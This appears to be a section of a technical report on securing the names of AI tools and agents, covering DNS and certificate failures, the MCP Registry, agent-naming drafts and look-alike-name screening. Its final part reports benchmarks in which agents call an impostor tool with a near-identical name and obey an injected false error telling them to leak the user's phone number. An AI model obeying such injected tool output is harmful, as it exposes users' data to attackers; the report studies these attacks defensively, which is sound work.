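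Checking a signature correctly is hard. One kind of signed record states that no names exist between two names in alphabetical order. In July 2026, ISC's *DNSSEC Validation Bypass via Out-of-Zone NSEC Next Field* (2026) disclosed that BIND accepted such a record even when the second name lay outside the signer's zone. The owner of any signed domain could therefore validly sign a statement that names in somebody else's domain didn't exist, and BIND would mark it as authenticated. ISC (2026) disclosed a second flaw the same day, which let a signature from the attacker's zone produce a wildcard (a record that answers for many names) that reached beyond that zone. The Hacker News' *BIND 9 Update Fixes 14 Flaws, Including an Unauthenticated Crash Over DNS-over-HTTPS* (2026) describes two more in September that let records from unrelated zones pass as proof. That month, The Hacker News' *Critical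 Unbound DNSSEC Validator Flaw Could Allow RCE* (2026) reported a memory error in the signature-checking code of Unbound, another DNS program, that might let a malicious zone run code on the resolver.

ISC knew of no attacks that used the BIND flaws. The flaws matter to hosts because they involved genuine signatures from the wrong signer. When a host verifies a signed tool definition, it has to check that the key is authorized to sign for that name, as well as that the signature is valid. It should check claims that a tool doesn't exist just as carefully. If an attacker convinces a host that the accounting provider's `send_invoice` no longer exists, and the host falls back on the only other tool with that name, the attacker has diverted the invoice without forging anything in the provider's name.

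### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Web browsers rely mainly on certificates to identify sites. A *certificate authority* is an organisation that browsers trust to confirm that a public key belongs to a domain, but that confirmation can itself depend on the DNS. Hubert and van Mook pointed out in 2009 that some authorities would issue a certificate to anyone who could answer an email sent to the domain, and the DNS determines where that email goes. An attacker who could falsify DNS answers for a few minutes might therefore get a genuine certificate that lasts much longer.

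In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered all names under `google.com`. Browsers accepted them because any trusted authority could vouch for any domain, even one whose owner had never dealt with it. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. Someone used that certificate to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses used by people in Iran. The certificate was discovered in late August, when Google's Chrome browser warned a Gmail user there. Chrome could detect it because it had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites could use. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

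Chrome detected the fraud by comparing the certificate with a binding it had already stored. That works for a browser maker's own sites but is hard for every site on the web. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper (2013) proposed a more general fix in *Certificate Transparency*. Authorities submit certificates to public logs, and browsers reject any certificate that comes without signed promises that logs will include it. Chrome has required this for newly issued certificates since 2018.

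A log combines the hashes of its certificates in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole log. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the log's operator supplies one hash per level, so a proof for a log of a billion certificates needs only about 30 hashes. Anyone can also check that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one, which makes it difficult to delete an entry unnoticed.

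Public logging gives a domain's owner a chance to discover a false certificate, provided that the owner checks the logs, but it doesn't stop an authority from issuing one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public DNS resolver run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare overlooked them until outsiders reported them in September 2025.

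Registries of tools and agents are in a similar position when they confirm that a server belongs to a particular company. If a registry confirms somebody else under the accounting firm's name, and shows users only the listings they search for, the firm may never see the false one. A public log of every confirmation would let the firm check, though a small firm is less likely than Cloudflare to have someone monitoring it.

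### Lapsed domains and abandoned subdomains

A name can also pass to a stranger without any forgery. Domain owners pay for fixed periods, and if they stop paying, anyone can eventually register the domain. The new owner receives whatever people and programs still send to it. In 2024 researchers at the security company watchTowr paid about $20 for `dotmobiregistry.net`, a lapsed domain that had once hosted the official service for looking up the owners of `.mobi` domains. More than 135,000 systems contacted it within days. Some belonged to certificate authorities, which used the service to find a domain owner's email address before issuing a certificate. The researchers could have supplied their own address for other people's domains.

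A company can lose control of a subdomain while it still owns the domain. Suppose `shop.foo.com` is an alias for `foo-shop` at a cloud company. The owner closes the shop and deletes the cloud service but forgets to remove the alias. If the cloud company lets another customer take the name `foo-shop`, that customer now controls what visitors see at `shop.foo.com` and can usually get a valid certificate for it. *All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) found 467 such exploitable records in 277 of the 10,000 most popular domains and 52 university zones. Kaminsky noted in 2008 that web browsers give subdomains some power over the main site, so a false subdomain can help an attacker compromise the main site.

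Registries commonly give an owner a few weeks to recover an expired domain, and many cloud companies ask a new customer to prove control of a domain by adding a record to the domain's zone. Owners can also remove a DNS alias before they delete the service it points to. None of these measures removes the old name from other people's software, documents and address books, where it may stay for years.

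If a host stored only the web address of the accounting provider's server when the user first connected, and the provider later closes, whoever buys the domain will receive the invoices over a properly encrypted connection. DNSSEC and Certificate Transparency wouldn't reveal the problem, because the buyer legitimately owns the name. Storing the server's public key would help, because the buyer doesn't have the matching private key.

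### Private names that become public

Companies often invent names for use on their own networks, such as `payroll.corp`. Inside the office, the company's resolver answers lookups for these names. When an employee opens the same laptop in a café, the lookup goes to the public DNS, which replies that `.corp` does not exist. This is harmless until someone creates a public `.corp`. The laptop may then receive an answer from a stranger and send them the employee's login details.

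ICANN faced the problem after it invited applications for new top-level domains in 2012. A study it commissioned in 2013 found that the root servers were already receiving far more queries for `.home` and `.corp` than for the other proposed names. In 2018 its board decided not to create `.corp`, `.home` or `.mail`. For most other new domains, ICANN required a trial of at least 90 days, called *controlled interruption*, in which affected queries received the address 127.0.53.53. That address leads back to the user's own machine, so no data reaches an outsider, and it is unusual enough that an administrator who notices it may search for it and find the explanation. In 2024 ICANN also reserved `.internal` for private use.

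These measures protect names directly under the root, so they did not cover `corp.com`, an ordinary, privately owned domain. Early versions of Microsoft's network directory used "corp" as an example name, and many companies kept it. When their Windows computers were away from the office, they sometimes looked for `corp.com` instead of the internal "corp" network. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2020 that more than 375,000 Windows PCs had tried to send data to `corp.com` during a test. Microsoft bought the domain that year to keep it away from criminals.

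Software developers made much the same mistake with packages, the ready-made code that build software downloads and adds to a program. A company might keep a package called `acme-billing` on its own server while its build software also searches a public catalogue where anyone may publish. In *Dependency Confusion*, Alex Birsan (2021) describes finding the names of such private packages in files that companies had exposed by accident. He published harmless packages under those names in the public catalogues, with very high version numbers. Some installers looked in both places and took the highest version, so his code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft.

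Birsan's attack worked because the installer treated two separate namespaces as one and chose between them by a version number that a stranger could set. He didn't have to break into a catalogue or forge a company's signature. Companies can prevent this by using a single catalogue that gives private names priority, or by putting private packages under a prefix they have registered publicly. They can also record a hash of the expected code. But every project has to be configured correctly, and a build machine with the old settings is still open to attack.

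The same fault can occur in a host that combines a company's private servers with public ones. Its designer has to decide what happens when a private tool is missing, perhaps because the employee is away from the office network. If the host then tries a public tool with the same name, it repeats the `.corp` error. A host that fails closed, meaning that it refuses to act, avoids this error and loses only the use of the tool. The order in which a host searches its servers when routing a call causes further problems.

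### Authentic answers and intended names

Kaminsky's forged replies and DigiNotar's certificates were false. The `google.com` certificate, for example, named a key that Google did not hold, and stronger authentication is the right remedy for that. But Birsan's packages and the answers from `dotmobiregistry.net` were authentic by the rules of their systems. Birsan had published the packages and the researchers had bought the domain, so a signature on either would have verified.

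The owner of a look-alike domain such as `acme-acounting.com` can also sign the zone with DNSSEC and obtain a properly logged certificate. Authentication shows that an answer is correct for the name requested, but not that the user, or the model acting for her, requested the right name. To check that, the host needs a record of which provider she meant, made before the request and stored where anyone hoping to receive the request can't alter it.

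## Checking who owns the name of a server or agent

Before a host can record which provider a user means, the provider needs a name that a stranger can't claim. Several projects now offer such names for servers and agents. Most check that whoever registers a name controls an internet domain or an account on a large website.

### The official MCP Registry

MCP's maintainers run the official MCP Registry, a public catalogue that lists servers but holds no code. Each entry gives a server's name, its description and where to get it, either as a package in a catalogue such as npm (for JavaScript) or at the web address of a running server. According to the MCP Registry's overview, marketplaces copy these entries, perhaps once an hour, and hosts should read the marketplaces instead of the registry.

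Each server name in the MCP Registry starts with a domain name written backwards. The owner of `acme-accounting.com` can publish a server as `com.acme-accounting/invoices`, and a GitHub user called alice can publish one as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. Publishers must first prove that they control the domain or GitHub account named before the slash, and the registry's authentication guide describes three ways to do this.

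The simplest way for publishers to prove they own a name is to log in to GitHub, which lets them use names under their own username. To use an organisation's name, they must be one of its owners on GitHub. The registry once accepted ordinary members too, so any of them could have overwritten the organisation's entries.

A publisher with a domain can use the DNS instead:

1. The publisher generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
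2. They put the public key in a TXT record, a DNS record that holds free text, at the top of the domain.
3. The registry's publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry looks up the record and checks the signature against the public key.

The third way uses the same keys and signature, but the publisher puts the public key in a file on the website at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`. The registry doesn't follow redirects when it fetches the file, so a faulty redirect on the company's site can't lead it to a stranger's key. However, anyone who can add files to the web server can claim the company's name, and in many companies more people can do that than can edit the DNS.

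The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so a former employee who kept an old private key can still publish until somebody deletes the matching record. Organisations can also publish through GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts stored with a project's code. A flaw report in releasealert.dev's *modelcontextprotocol/registry* describes code that granted permission to publish according to which account owned the project. If the registry still works this way, anyone who can edit such a script can publish under the organisation's name without being an owner.

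### What a registry entry proves

A successful login proves that the publisher controlled a domain or a GitHub account at that moment, but not that the account belongs to the company the user has in mind. Suppose the accounting firm owns `acme-accounting.com` but has never used GitHub. A stranger can open a GitHub account called `acme-accounting`, publish `io.github.acme-accounting/invoices` and copy the firm's description. The registry would verify that name correctly, and a customer who doesn't know which prefix the firm uses could easily choose it.

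The registry also checks that a package belongs with the name, as MCP Registry's guide to package types describes. For an npm package, the developer writes the server's registry name inside the package, so a stranger can't list somebody else's package under their own name. The check is much weaker for MCPB files, which are ready-made bundles that developers post on GitHub or GitLab. The file's address only has to contain "mcp", and the entry has to include a hash of the file. Hosts use the hash to confirm that they downloaded the listed file, but it doesn't show who made the file. A server that runs only at a web address has no package, so its publisher skips this step, according to MCP Registry's publishing tutorial.

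Users who install packages directly from npm have even less evidence of who owns a name. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an addition such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of these maintainers probably just wrote their own connection to the same popular product, but users can't tell from the names which package, if any, comes from the product's maker.

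An entry also does not show that the provider is honest or the code is safe. The registry leaves code scanning to package catalogues and marketplaces, and MCP Registry's moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but leave servers with security vulnerabilities in place. When the preview began, Model Context Protocol (2025) also invited users to report impersonators, which maintainers can then remove. Maintainers usually remove an entry by marking it "deleted", which leaves its details readable. Each marketplace then has to check for the mark, and a host that has already installed the server keeps it.

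The checks have failed at least twice. One flaw affected container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. If the registry sent an image catalogue too many requests and was refused, it accepted the entry without checking who owned the image. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) notes that the registry treated the same failure as an error for every other package type. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) dates the disclosure to 14 May and lists a fix in version 1.7.9. The maintainers rated the flaw low severity, according to GCVE's *OCI ownership validation skips label-match check* (2026), but such a check should reject an entry when it cannot confirm the owner. The other flaw let the operator of one copy of the registry reuse a publisher's GitHub login on another copy and publish under that person's name.

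The registry is still a preview. At the end of November 2026, its documentation warned of breaking changes and data resets. In April, Model Context Protocol's charter for the registry's working group listed general availability as an idea with no target date. The project timeline in *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on 24 November, shows no general release either. A host that relies on a registry entry should therefore keep its own copy.

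The model doesn't automatically get the registry's name for a server, because the tool definitions come from the server and the registry doesn't check them. If two servers each offer a `send_invoice` tool, the model gets no information about who controls either one unless the host adds each server's verified name.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) brings similar checks to agents from different companies that deal with one another. The original 2025 proposal gave each agent a name in six parts: protocol, agent, capability, provider, version and an extension for other details. An invoicing agent might have been named `a2a://invoicer.InvoiceSending.AcmeCorp.v1.0.eu`. A person or a model can guess from this name what the agent does. But if several companies were called Acme, the registry would have to decide which one could use `AcmeCorp`. The name would also have to change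 if the agent's main capability changed.

Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, reduced the name to a fixed `ans` label, a version and a domain, as in `ans://v1.0.0.invoices.acme-accounting.com`. Their April text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Registration works as follows:

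1. The provider sends a Registration Authority the agent's domain, its version number and at least one address where it runs.
2. The authority checks that the provider controls the domain, by asking for a particular value in the DNS or on the website.
3. The provider receives two certificates. The server certificate comes from an ordinary certificate authority and covers the domain. The identity certificate covers the full name, including the version, and comes from a private authority because the rules for public ones don't allow names of this kind.
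4. The authority adds the registration to a public append-only log, similar to those of Certificate Transparency.
5. The provider publishes DNS records that lead to the agent and to its log entry.

Providers have to repeat this for every change to the agent's software, so the log shows which version a provider declared and when, but not which version is running.

A client that contacts the agent chooses how much to check:

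| Tier | The client checks | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate | The same as for an ordinary secure website |
| Silver | Also a fingerprint of the certificate in a DNS record signed with DNSSEC | A certificate that some authority issued wrongly doesn't match |
| Gold | Also the entry in the log | Someone registered the agent, and nobody has altered the record |

The tiers describe the client's checks, not the quality of the agent, so two clients can reach different tiers with the same agent. Few agents could reach Silver now, because few domains have a complete chain of DNSSEC signatures. For other agents, the client falls back to checking the certificate alone.

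Courtney and colleagues introduce their design with the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, while an attacker has registered a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. ANS alone doesn't prevent this attack, since the attacker can register an agent under the look-alike domain and pass all three tiers. The draft lets a provider add a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that identifies an organisation, and leaves it to outside services to score agents on such evidence. These additions are optional, and the payment agent still has to know the right supplier's code or domain beforehand.

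ANS handles changes in domain ownership better. The Registration Authority rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and new version, and a separate monitor watches its public ownership record. If the owner has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. A client that consults the log would then learn that the accounting firm's old domain has a new owner, but only after one of these checks.

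### Publishing agents in the DNS

Two other drafts use no registration authority and put information about an agent directly into DNS records. Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026) call their version DNS-AID in *DNS for AI Discovery*. To reach the agent at `invoices.acme-accounting.com`, a client looks up its SVCB record, an existing record type that describes how to connect to a service. The record gives the agent's address, its protocol and optionally a hash of the document that describes its abilities. A client that has only the company's domain can look up `_index._agents.acme-accounting.com`, which leads to a list of the company's agents. DNS-AID's *DNS-based Agent Identification and Discovery* provides working software for this.

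The domain's owner controls all of these records and can delete them, although resolvers may keep old answers for a while (an hour in the draft's examples). Mozley and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record can lead to a malicious agent, and that the description can contain instructions meant to manipulate the model that reads it. The hash only confirms that the description is the one the owner published.

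Verisign, which operates the `.com` registry, has a competing draft. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) defines two new record types. AIDISCA holds everything a client needs to connect: protocol, abilities, address and certificate details. The draft puts these in a single record because a client that collects them from several places may end up with an incomplete or inconsistent set. AIINDEX lists the agents that a domain's owner wants to advertise.

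The main security difference is that DAN requires DNSSEC and DNS-AID only recommends it. Under DAN, a client must reject any record without a valid signature, so most companies would have to sign their domains before they could use it. DNS-AID would be much easier to introduce, but many of its early records would probably be unsigned, and an attacker could replace unsigned records by poisoning a resolver's cache.

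In both drafts, the agent may run under another company's domain, such as a cloud provider's. The user may not recognize the machine's address, so a host that asks her to approve a connection should display the domain that published the record.

### AgentDNS, NANDA and decentralized identifiers

AgentDNS, a 2025 proposal from a team that includes researchers at China Telecom, would create a new root for agents, similar to the DNS root. Its names have the form `agentdns://organisation/category/name`. Organisations would register with a single root service, which would also answer searches in plain language, authenticate callers and handle payments. The DNS divides control among thousands of registrars and zone owners, so no one can refuse look-alike names everywhere at once. The operator of the AgentDNS root could, but it could also remove a company from every search or make a mistake that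 affects every agent.

NANDA, a project that began at MIT, uses a small central index that maps an agent's identifier to the address of a separate document, called AgentFacts. This document describes the agent and can carry signed statements from outside parties, such as an auditor. The index operator can drop an agent, and an auditor can withdraw its own statement without affecting the name. A newcomer can copy the description but not the auditor's signature. The signature helps only if the host knows which auditors to trust, because a dishonest provider can set up its own auditor.

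Decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2022, cover several kinds of name. Each DID leads to a document that lists public keys, but the rules depend on the second part of the identifier. A `did:key` contains the public key itself, so it is self-certifying and nobody can take it away, but nobody can revoke it if a thief copies the private key. The document for `did:web:acme-accounting.com` is a file on that website, so whoever controls the domain can replace the keys. A host that accepts DIDs without specifying which kinds has therefore not decided whom it trusts. Courtney and colleagues allow a DID as optional evidence of who operates an agent, and they suggest DIDs as future permanent identifiers.

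### Signed Agent Cards

A2A lets a provider sign its Agent Card. The signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the holder of some key signed it. But the signed data can include a web address for fetching the key, and the signer chooses that address. An impostor can copy the accounting firm's name and description into a new card, sign it with a new key and link to that key on the impostor's own website. A client that accepts any valid signature will accept this card. To catch the impostor, the client has to get the key from a source it already associates with the firm, such as the firm's domain.

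The card's name is still a nickname, with or without a signature. In most of the other schemes, too, the text that reaches the model is easier to copy than the name that somebody checked:

| Scheme | Who can withdraw a name | What a newcomer can imitate | What the model sees | Place on Zooko's triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The maintainers, GitHub or the domain's registrar | The description, or a similar account or domain | Tool definitions, plus the name if the host adds it | Secure and human-meaningful |
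| ANS version 2 | The provider, the Registration Authority or the registrar | The display name and description, or a similar domain | Usually the display name and description | Secure and human-meaningful |
| DNS-AID and DAN | The domain's owner or the registrar | The list of abilities, or a similar domain | The domain, if the host passes it on, and the abilities | Secure and human-meaningful |
| AgentDNS | The operator of the root | A similar organisation name, if the root allows it | Search results with names and descriptions | Secure and human-meaningful |
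| NANDA | The index operator | The description, but not another party's signature | The description and any signed statements | Depends on the identifier that the index uses |
| `did:key` | Nobody | A few characters of the key | A random-looking string | Secure and decentralised |
| `did:web` | The domain's owner or the registrar | A similar domain | A domain name | Secure and human-meaningful |
| Signed Agent Card | Nobody, because no one assigns the name | The whole card, under a different key | The provider's own name and description | Decentralised and human-meaningful |

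"Secure" in the table assumes the authorities act properly. The 2025 version of ANS would also have been secure and human-meaningful if its registry policed the providers' names.

### The dispute over using the DNS

The strongest argument for the DNS is that companies already have domains, and their customers often know those domains. The business owner can find `acme-accounting.com` on her contract or an old invoice. A new system would have to decide again which company deserves which name, and squatters quickly exploited that stage in Namecoin and the Ethereum Name Service. Mozley and colleagues add that DNS records let clients and agents connect without a marketplace between them.

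Opponents object that agent names would be subject to the DNS's costs and to its authorities, which can take a name away. The cost is less of a problem for companies, because the owner of a domain can create any number of names under it without further registration fees. It matters more to individual developers who have no domain. These drafts were also written by people with commercial interests, since Verisign and GoDaddy, where Courtney works, both earn money from domain registrations.

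IETF (2026) recorded much of this disagreement in the minutes of a July meeting in Vienna about whether to form a working group. Steven Mih said that many of the agents he deals with have no domain, and that their operators shouldn't become "second class citizens with trust". Stephen Farrell doubted that the DNS could answer requests such as finding an MRI scan. Eric Rescorla said that whether to use the DNS was a "comically premature question" when nobody had agreed on what to build. Ramesh Raskar, who leads NANDA, suggested a hybrid in which different parties could maintain an agent's identity, its description and the running software.

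Farrell is right about searching, but that isn't a reason to avoid using domains as names, since DNS-AID and DAN both leave open-ended search to other services. Mih's objection is harder to answer. The MCP Registry gives people without domains a free name through GitHub, but this replaces one authority with another. GitHub can close an account, and it lets new users take usernames that earlier holders have given up, which recreates the problem of lapsed domains. A `did:key` avoids both authorities, but the user then has to learn from another source whose key it is.

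The IETF now has a working group called DAWN, whose approved charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), dates from 22 October. The group will define how a client finds an agent on a local network, inside an organisation or at a cooperating organisation. It will consider the DNS as a basis, but the charter doesn't mention ANS, DNS-AID or DAN. All three are individual submissions rather than working group documents, and none is a standard. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless replaced. The April text of ANS reached its expiry date on 15 October and the May text of DNS-AID on 28 November, while DAN's June text expires on 7 December.

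The charter excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them. Some people at the Vienna meeting had objected to leaving trust out, because a search across the internet may well turn up malicious agents. In the IETF's August review of the charter, Charles Eckel welcomed the narrow scope and noted that another group, WIMSE, was adopting a draft on agents' identity and authorisation.

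## Screening out look-alike names

A stranger who registers `acme-acounting.com` can pass an ownership check, but the attack works only if somebody mistakes the name for `acme-accounting.com`. A *confusable* is a name that a given reader is liable to mistake for another. A host has two kinds of reader, the people who approve connections and the model that picks tools. Browser makers have been protecting people from confusables for more than twenty years, and a host can reuse most of their checks, but much less is known about which names a model confuses.

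### Domain names in other alphabets

Domain names originally used only the letters a to z, digits and hyphens. Most of the world writes with other characters, so engineers introduced *internationalised domain names* (IDNs). These can contain letters from across Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. The DNS itself did not change, so a browser translates each part of an IDN into ASCII, the basic set of Latin letters, digits and symbols, before looking it up. The Austrian railway's `öbb.at`, for example, becomes `xn--bb-eka.at`. The encoding, *Punycode* (Costello, 2003), gives each Unicode string its own ASCII form, which software can convert back without loss.

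Two names that look the same on screen can be different names in the DNS. For example, the Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а, which Russian uses, is U+0430, but they look identical in most fonts.

In 2002, Gabrilovich and Gontmakher registered `microsoft.com` with a Russian c and o to demonstrate the danger. Most browsers still needed an add-on to show such names. Their paper, *The Homograph Attack*, describes an attacker who imitates a bank's address in the same way and passes all traffic on to the real bank. Customers would notice nothing, and the attacker could collect passwords for years. Cruder imitations already existed, such as `micr0s0ft.com` with zeros, but a careful reader can spot the zeros.

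Browsers soon added support for IDNs, which made the attack practical. Eric Johanson's advisory *state of homograph attacks* (2005), posted to the Full Disclosure security mailing list, linked to a page whose address appeared as `www.paypal.com` but whose DNS name was `www.xn--pypal-4ve.com`. Firefox, Safari and Opera all displayed the false address, while Internet Explorer was unaffected because it didn't support IDNs. Opera's makers answered that they had implemented IDNs correctly and would change nothing. The translation did work as designed, and the weakness was in what the browser showed the user.

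### How registries and browsers responded

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, at first relied on the registries that run top-level domains to screen out look-alike names. Mozilla's *IDN-enabled TLDs* lists the top-level domains in which its software displayed IDNs. To get on the list, a registry had to publish which characters it allowed and, if any looked alike, have a way to stop two customers from holding look-alike names. Everywhere else, Firefox showed the Punycode.

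ICANN issued guidelines for registries in 2003 and revised them in November 2005, nine months after the PayPal demonstration (ICANN 2012). The central rule, in the draft wording of ICANN's *Commingling of cross-script code points in a single IDN table*, is that all characters in one part of a name must come from the same script, except in languages that normally mix scripts, such as Japanese. But ICANN's *Guidelines for the Implementation of Internationalized Domain Names* (2022) offers the rules to country domains only as best practice.

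Mozilla's list became hard to maintain because many registries never applied and ICANN was about to create a large number of new domains. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, Firefox began checking the names themselves in 2012. It shows a name in readable form if the letters come from one script or a permitted combination of scripts, and in Punycode otherwise, so a PayPal address with one Cyrillic letter appears as `xn--pypal-4ve.com`.

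*Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) shows that a look-alike name can pass a check for mixed scripts. Zheng registered `xn--80ak6aa92e.com`, which Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as `apple.com`. It passes the check because all five letters in the displayed "apple" are Cyrillic. Chrome's developers had a fix two months after he reported the problem. Mozilla declined to make one, arguing that a browser can't compare a name with every other domain in existence, that only registries can stop their customers from imitating one another, and that stricter display rules would make non-Latin scripts second-class.

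Chrome's developers reduced that unfairness by considering the context. Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, describes its rules in *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*. If a label consists entirely of Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, Chrome shows Punycode under `.com` but not under `.ru`, where Cyrillic names are common. Chrome also compares each name with a list of popular domains. When the developers added this check, comparing a name with a list of 10,000 domains took about 2 microseconds, according to Chromium's *Add checks against spoofing attempt at top domains*.

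Chrome also blocks a page with a full-screen warning if its name is confusable with one of 500 top domains or with a site the user has recently used. The user's own sites are the better model for a host, because a business owner relies on only a few names, and an impostor who wants her invoices has to imitate one of them.

### The skeleton procedure

To compare names, Chrome reduces each one to a *skeleton*, a string that is the same for all names that look alike. Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines the procedure:

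1. Split each accented letter into a plain letter and a separate accent.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible, such as the zero-width joiner.
3. Replace each remaining character with its *prototype*, the character or characters that stand for everything that looks like it. The consortium publishes a table of these.
4. Repeat the first step, in case a prototype contains an accented letter.

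Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical. Names with right-to-left letters, such as Hebrew ones, need an extra step at the start that puts the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen. Here is the procedure on the real "paypal" and on the version from the 2005 demonstration:

| Step | Real name | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p, a, y, p, a, l | p, Cyrillic а (U+0430), y, p, a, l |
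| 1. Split accents | No change | No change |
| 2. Delete invisible characters | No change | No change |
| 3. Replace with prototypes | No change | U+0430 becomes a (U+0061) |
| 4. Split accents again | No change | No change |
| Skeleton | `paypal` | `paypal` |

The table of prototypes also covers some ASCII characters. The digit 1 becomes l, and m becomes the two letters rn. In a test file from Chromium (2018), the skeleton of `wmhtb.com` is `wrnhtb.corn`. Skeletons are only for comparison. The Unicode Consortium warns that they can change between Unicode versions, so a host that stores them has to recalculate them after an update.

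Programmers can also go wrong by combining the skeleton with another common clean-up, NFKC, which replaces unusual forms of a character with the ordinary one. paultendo points out in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the two sometimes give different results. For example, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into s, but the skeleton table turns it into f, which it resembles. A tool called `ſend_invoice` therefore collides with `send_invoice` only if NFKC runs first.

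A host should compare each new name with names already in use. Checking whether a name could have a look-alike in another script is much less useful. Even the word "circle" has a Cyrillic look-alike, and the Unicode Consortium expects this test to flag many legitimate names.

### What plain ASCII leaves

MCP's specification recommends that a tool name contain only uppercase or lowercase letters from A to Z, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A host that enforces this keeps Cyrillic letters, accents and invisible characters out of tool names, where few programmers need them. The rule doesn't cover a tool's description or display title, or the name in an A2A Agent Card, and people see these when they approve a connection.

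Imitators were making look-alike names from ASCII characters long before IDNs. According to Fortune (2017), the security expert Bruce Schneier warned about "PayPaI", which ends in a capital i, years before Zheng's demonstration. The table shows how some imitations of a tool called `confirm_bill` fare. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

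| Imitation | Allowed by MCP's character set | Same skeleton | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| `confirm_bіll` (Cyrillic і) | No | Yes | 1 |
| `confirrn_bill` | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| `confirm_bi1l` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| `Confirm_Bill` | Yes | No | 2 |
| `confirm-bill` | Yes | No | 1 |
| `confirm_bill_v1` | Yes | No | 3 |
| `approve_invoice` | Yes | No | Large |

If a host converts names to lower case before it computes skeletons, "PayPaI", spelled with a capital I, becomes "paypai" and no longer matches "paypal". If it converts them only afterwards, "Mail" and "mail" don't match, because computing the skeleton turns m into rn but not M. The host can compare names in both orders and accept a match from either.

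Some attackers exploit mistyped names rather than misread ones. In *typosquatting*, they register likely misspellings and wait for people to type them. For a 2016 thesis, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded more than 200 harmless packages with misspelt names to public catalogues for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. Over several months, his code ran on more than 17,000 computers.

### What is confusable to a model

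A language model processes text as tokens, not letter shapes. A Cyrillic а produces different tokens from a Latin a, and rn produces different tokens from m, so a name that fools a person may be easy for the model to distinguish. The model may still correct the odd spelling to the name it imitates, as it would a user's typo.

Researchers have tested models on look-alike characters, but mostly not on choosing tools. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the input to translation systems and text classifiers with look-alike letters, invisible characters and similar tricks. One such change could noticeably reduce a system's performance, and three were enough to break most systems. Those systems were much weaker than today's models, and the result doesn't show which of two tools with look-alike names an agent would call. An auditor can measure that directly by putting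 both tools in the list, swapping their order between runs and counting the calls.

Names with similar meanings are a bigger problem. If the user asks the agent to report a broken printer, `create_ticket` and `open_issue` fit about equally well, yet they are spelled so differently that a person comparing them wouldn't confuse them and a spelling check wouldn't flag them. `get_user` and `set_user` differ by one letter but do opposite things. *MCP-38* recommends that hosts remove text that could bias the choice of tool, but two tools with honest descriptions can still be hard to tell apart.

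### Near-identical names in two benchmarks

Two groups have measured how often agents fall for a tool whose name closely resembles a real tool's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. The attacker's tool copied a real tool's description and added `_v1` to its name, as in `search_key_words_v1` for `search_key_words`. An agent that called the copy received a false error message containing a harmful instruction, such as to write the user's phone number to a certain file. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out that instruction. The average success rate was 14.62%, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 to 35% for the small model Qwen3 8B.

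Models chose the wrong tool more often than that, because an agent could call the copy and then ignore its message. In a separate test with the same kind of error message and no honest tool to choose instead, GPT-5 obeyed only 1.31% of the time. Its 0% therefore reveals almost nothing about which tool it picked. For models that usually obeyed, dividing one rate by the other gives a rough estimate:

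| Model | Obeyed when only the attacker's tool was on offer | Obeyed when the real tool was there too | Estimated share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 35.00% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.90% | 15.00% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 15.00% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 13.75% | 16% |

The estimate assumes that a model is equally likely to obey the error in both tests. If an agent with a good alternative is more likely to ignore the error, the true share is higher. Still, Qwen3 8B seems to have done no better than chance, while the stronger models usually chose the name without the suffix. The description mattered more than the name. When the attacker instead opened the copied description with "This is the best tool in the world", average success with the same false error rose to 30.38%.

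Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *MCPSECBENCH*. The February 2026 revision of their 2025 benchmark covers Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the code editor Cursor. They added a malicious tool with almost the same name as a harmless one, and all three hosts chose it in 15 out of 15 tries. Two protective add-ons made no difference on Claude Desktop or Cursor. With GPT-4.1, one lowered the rate to 40% and the other to 67%.

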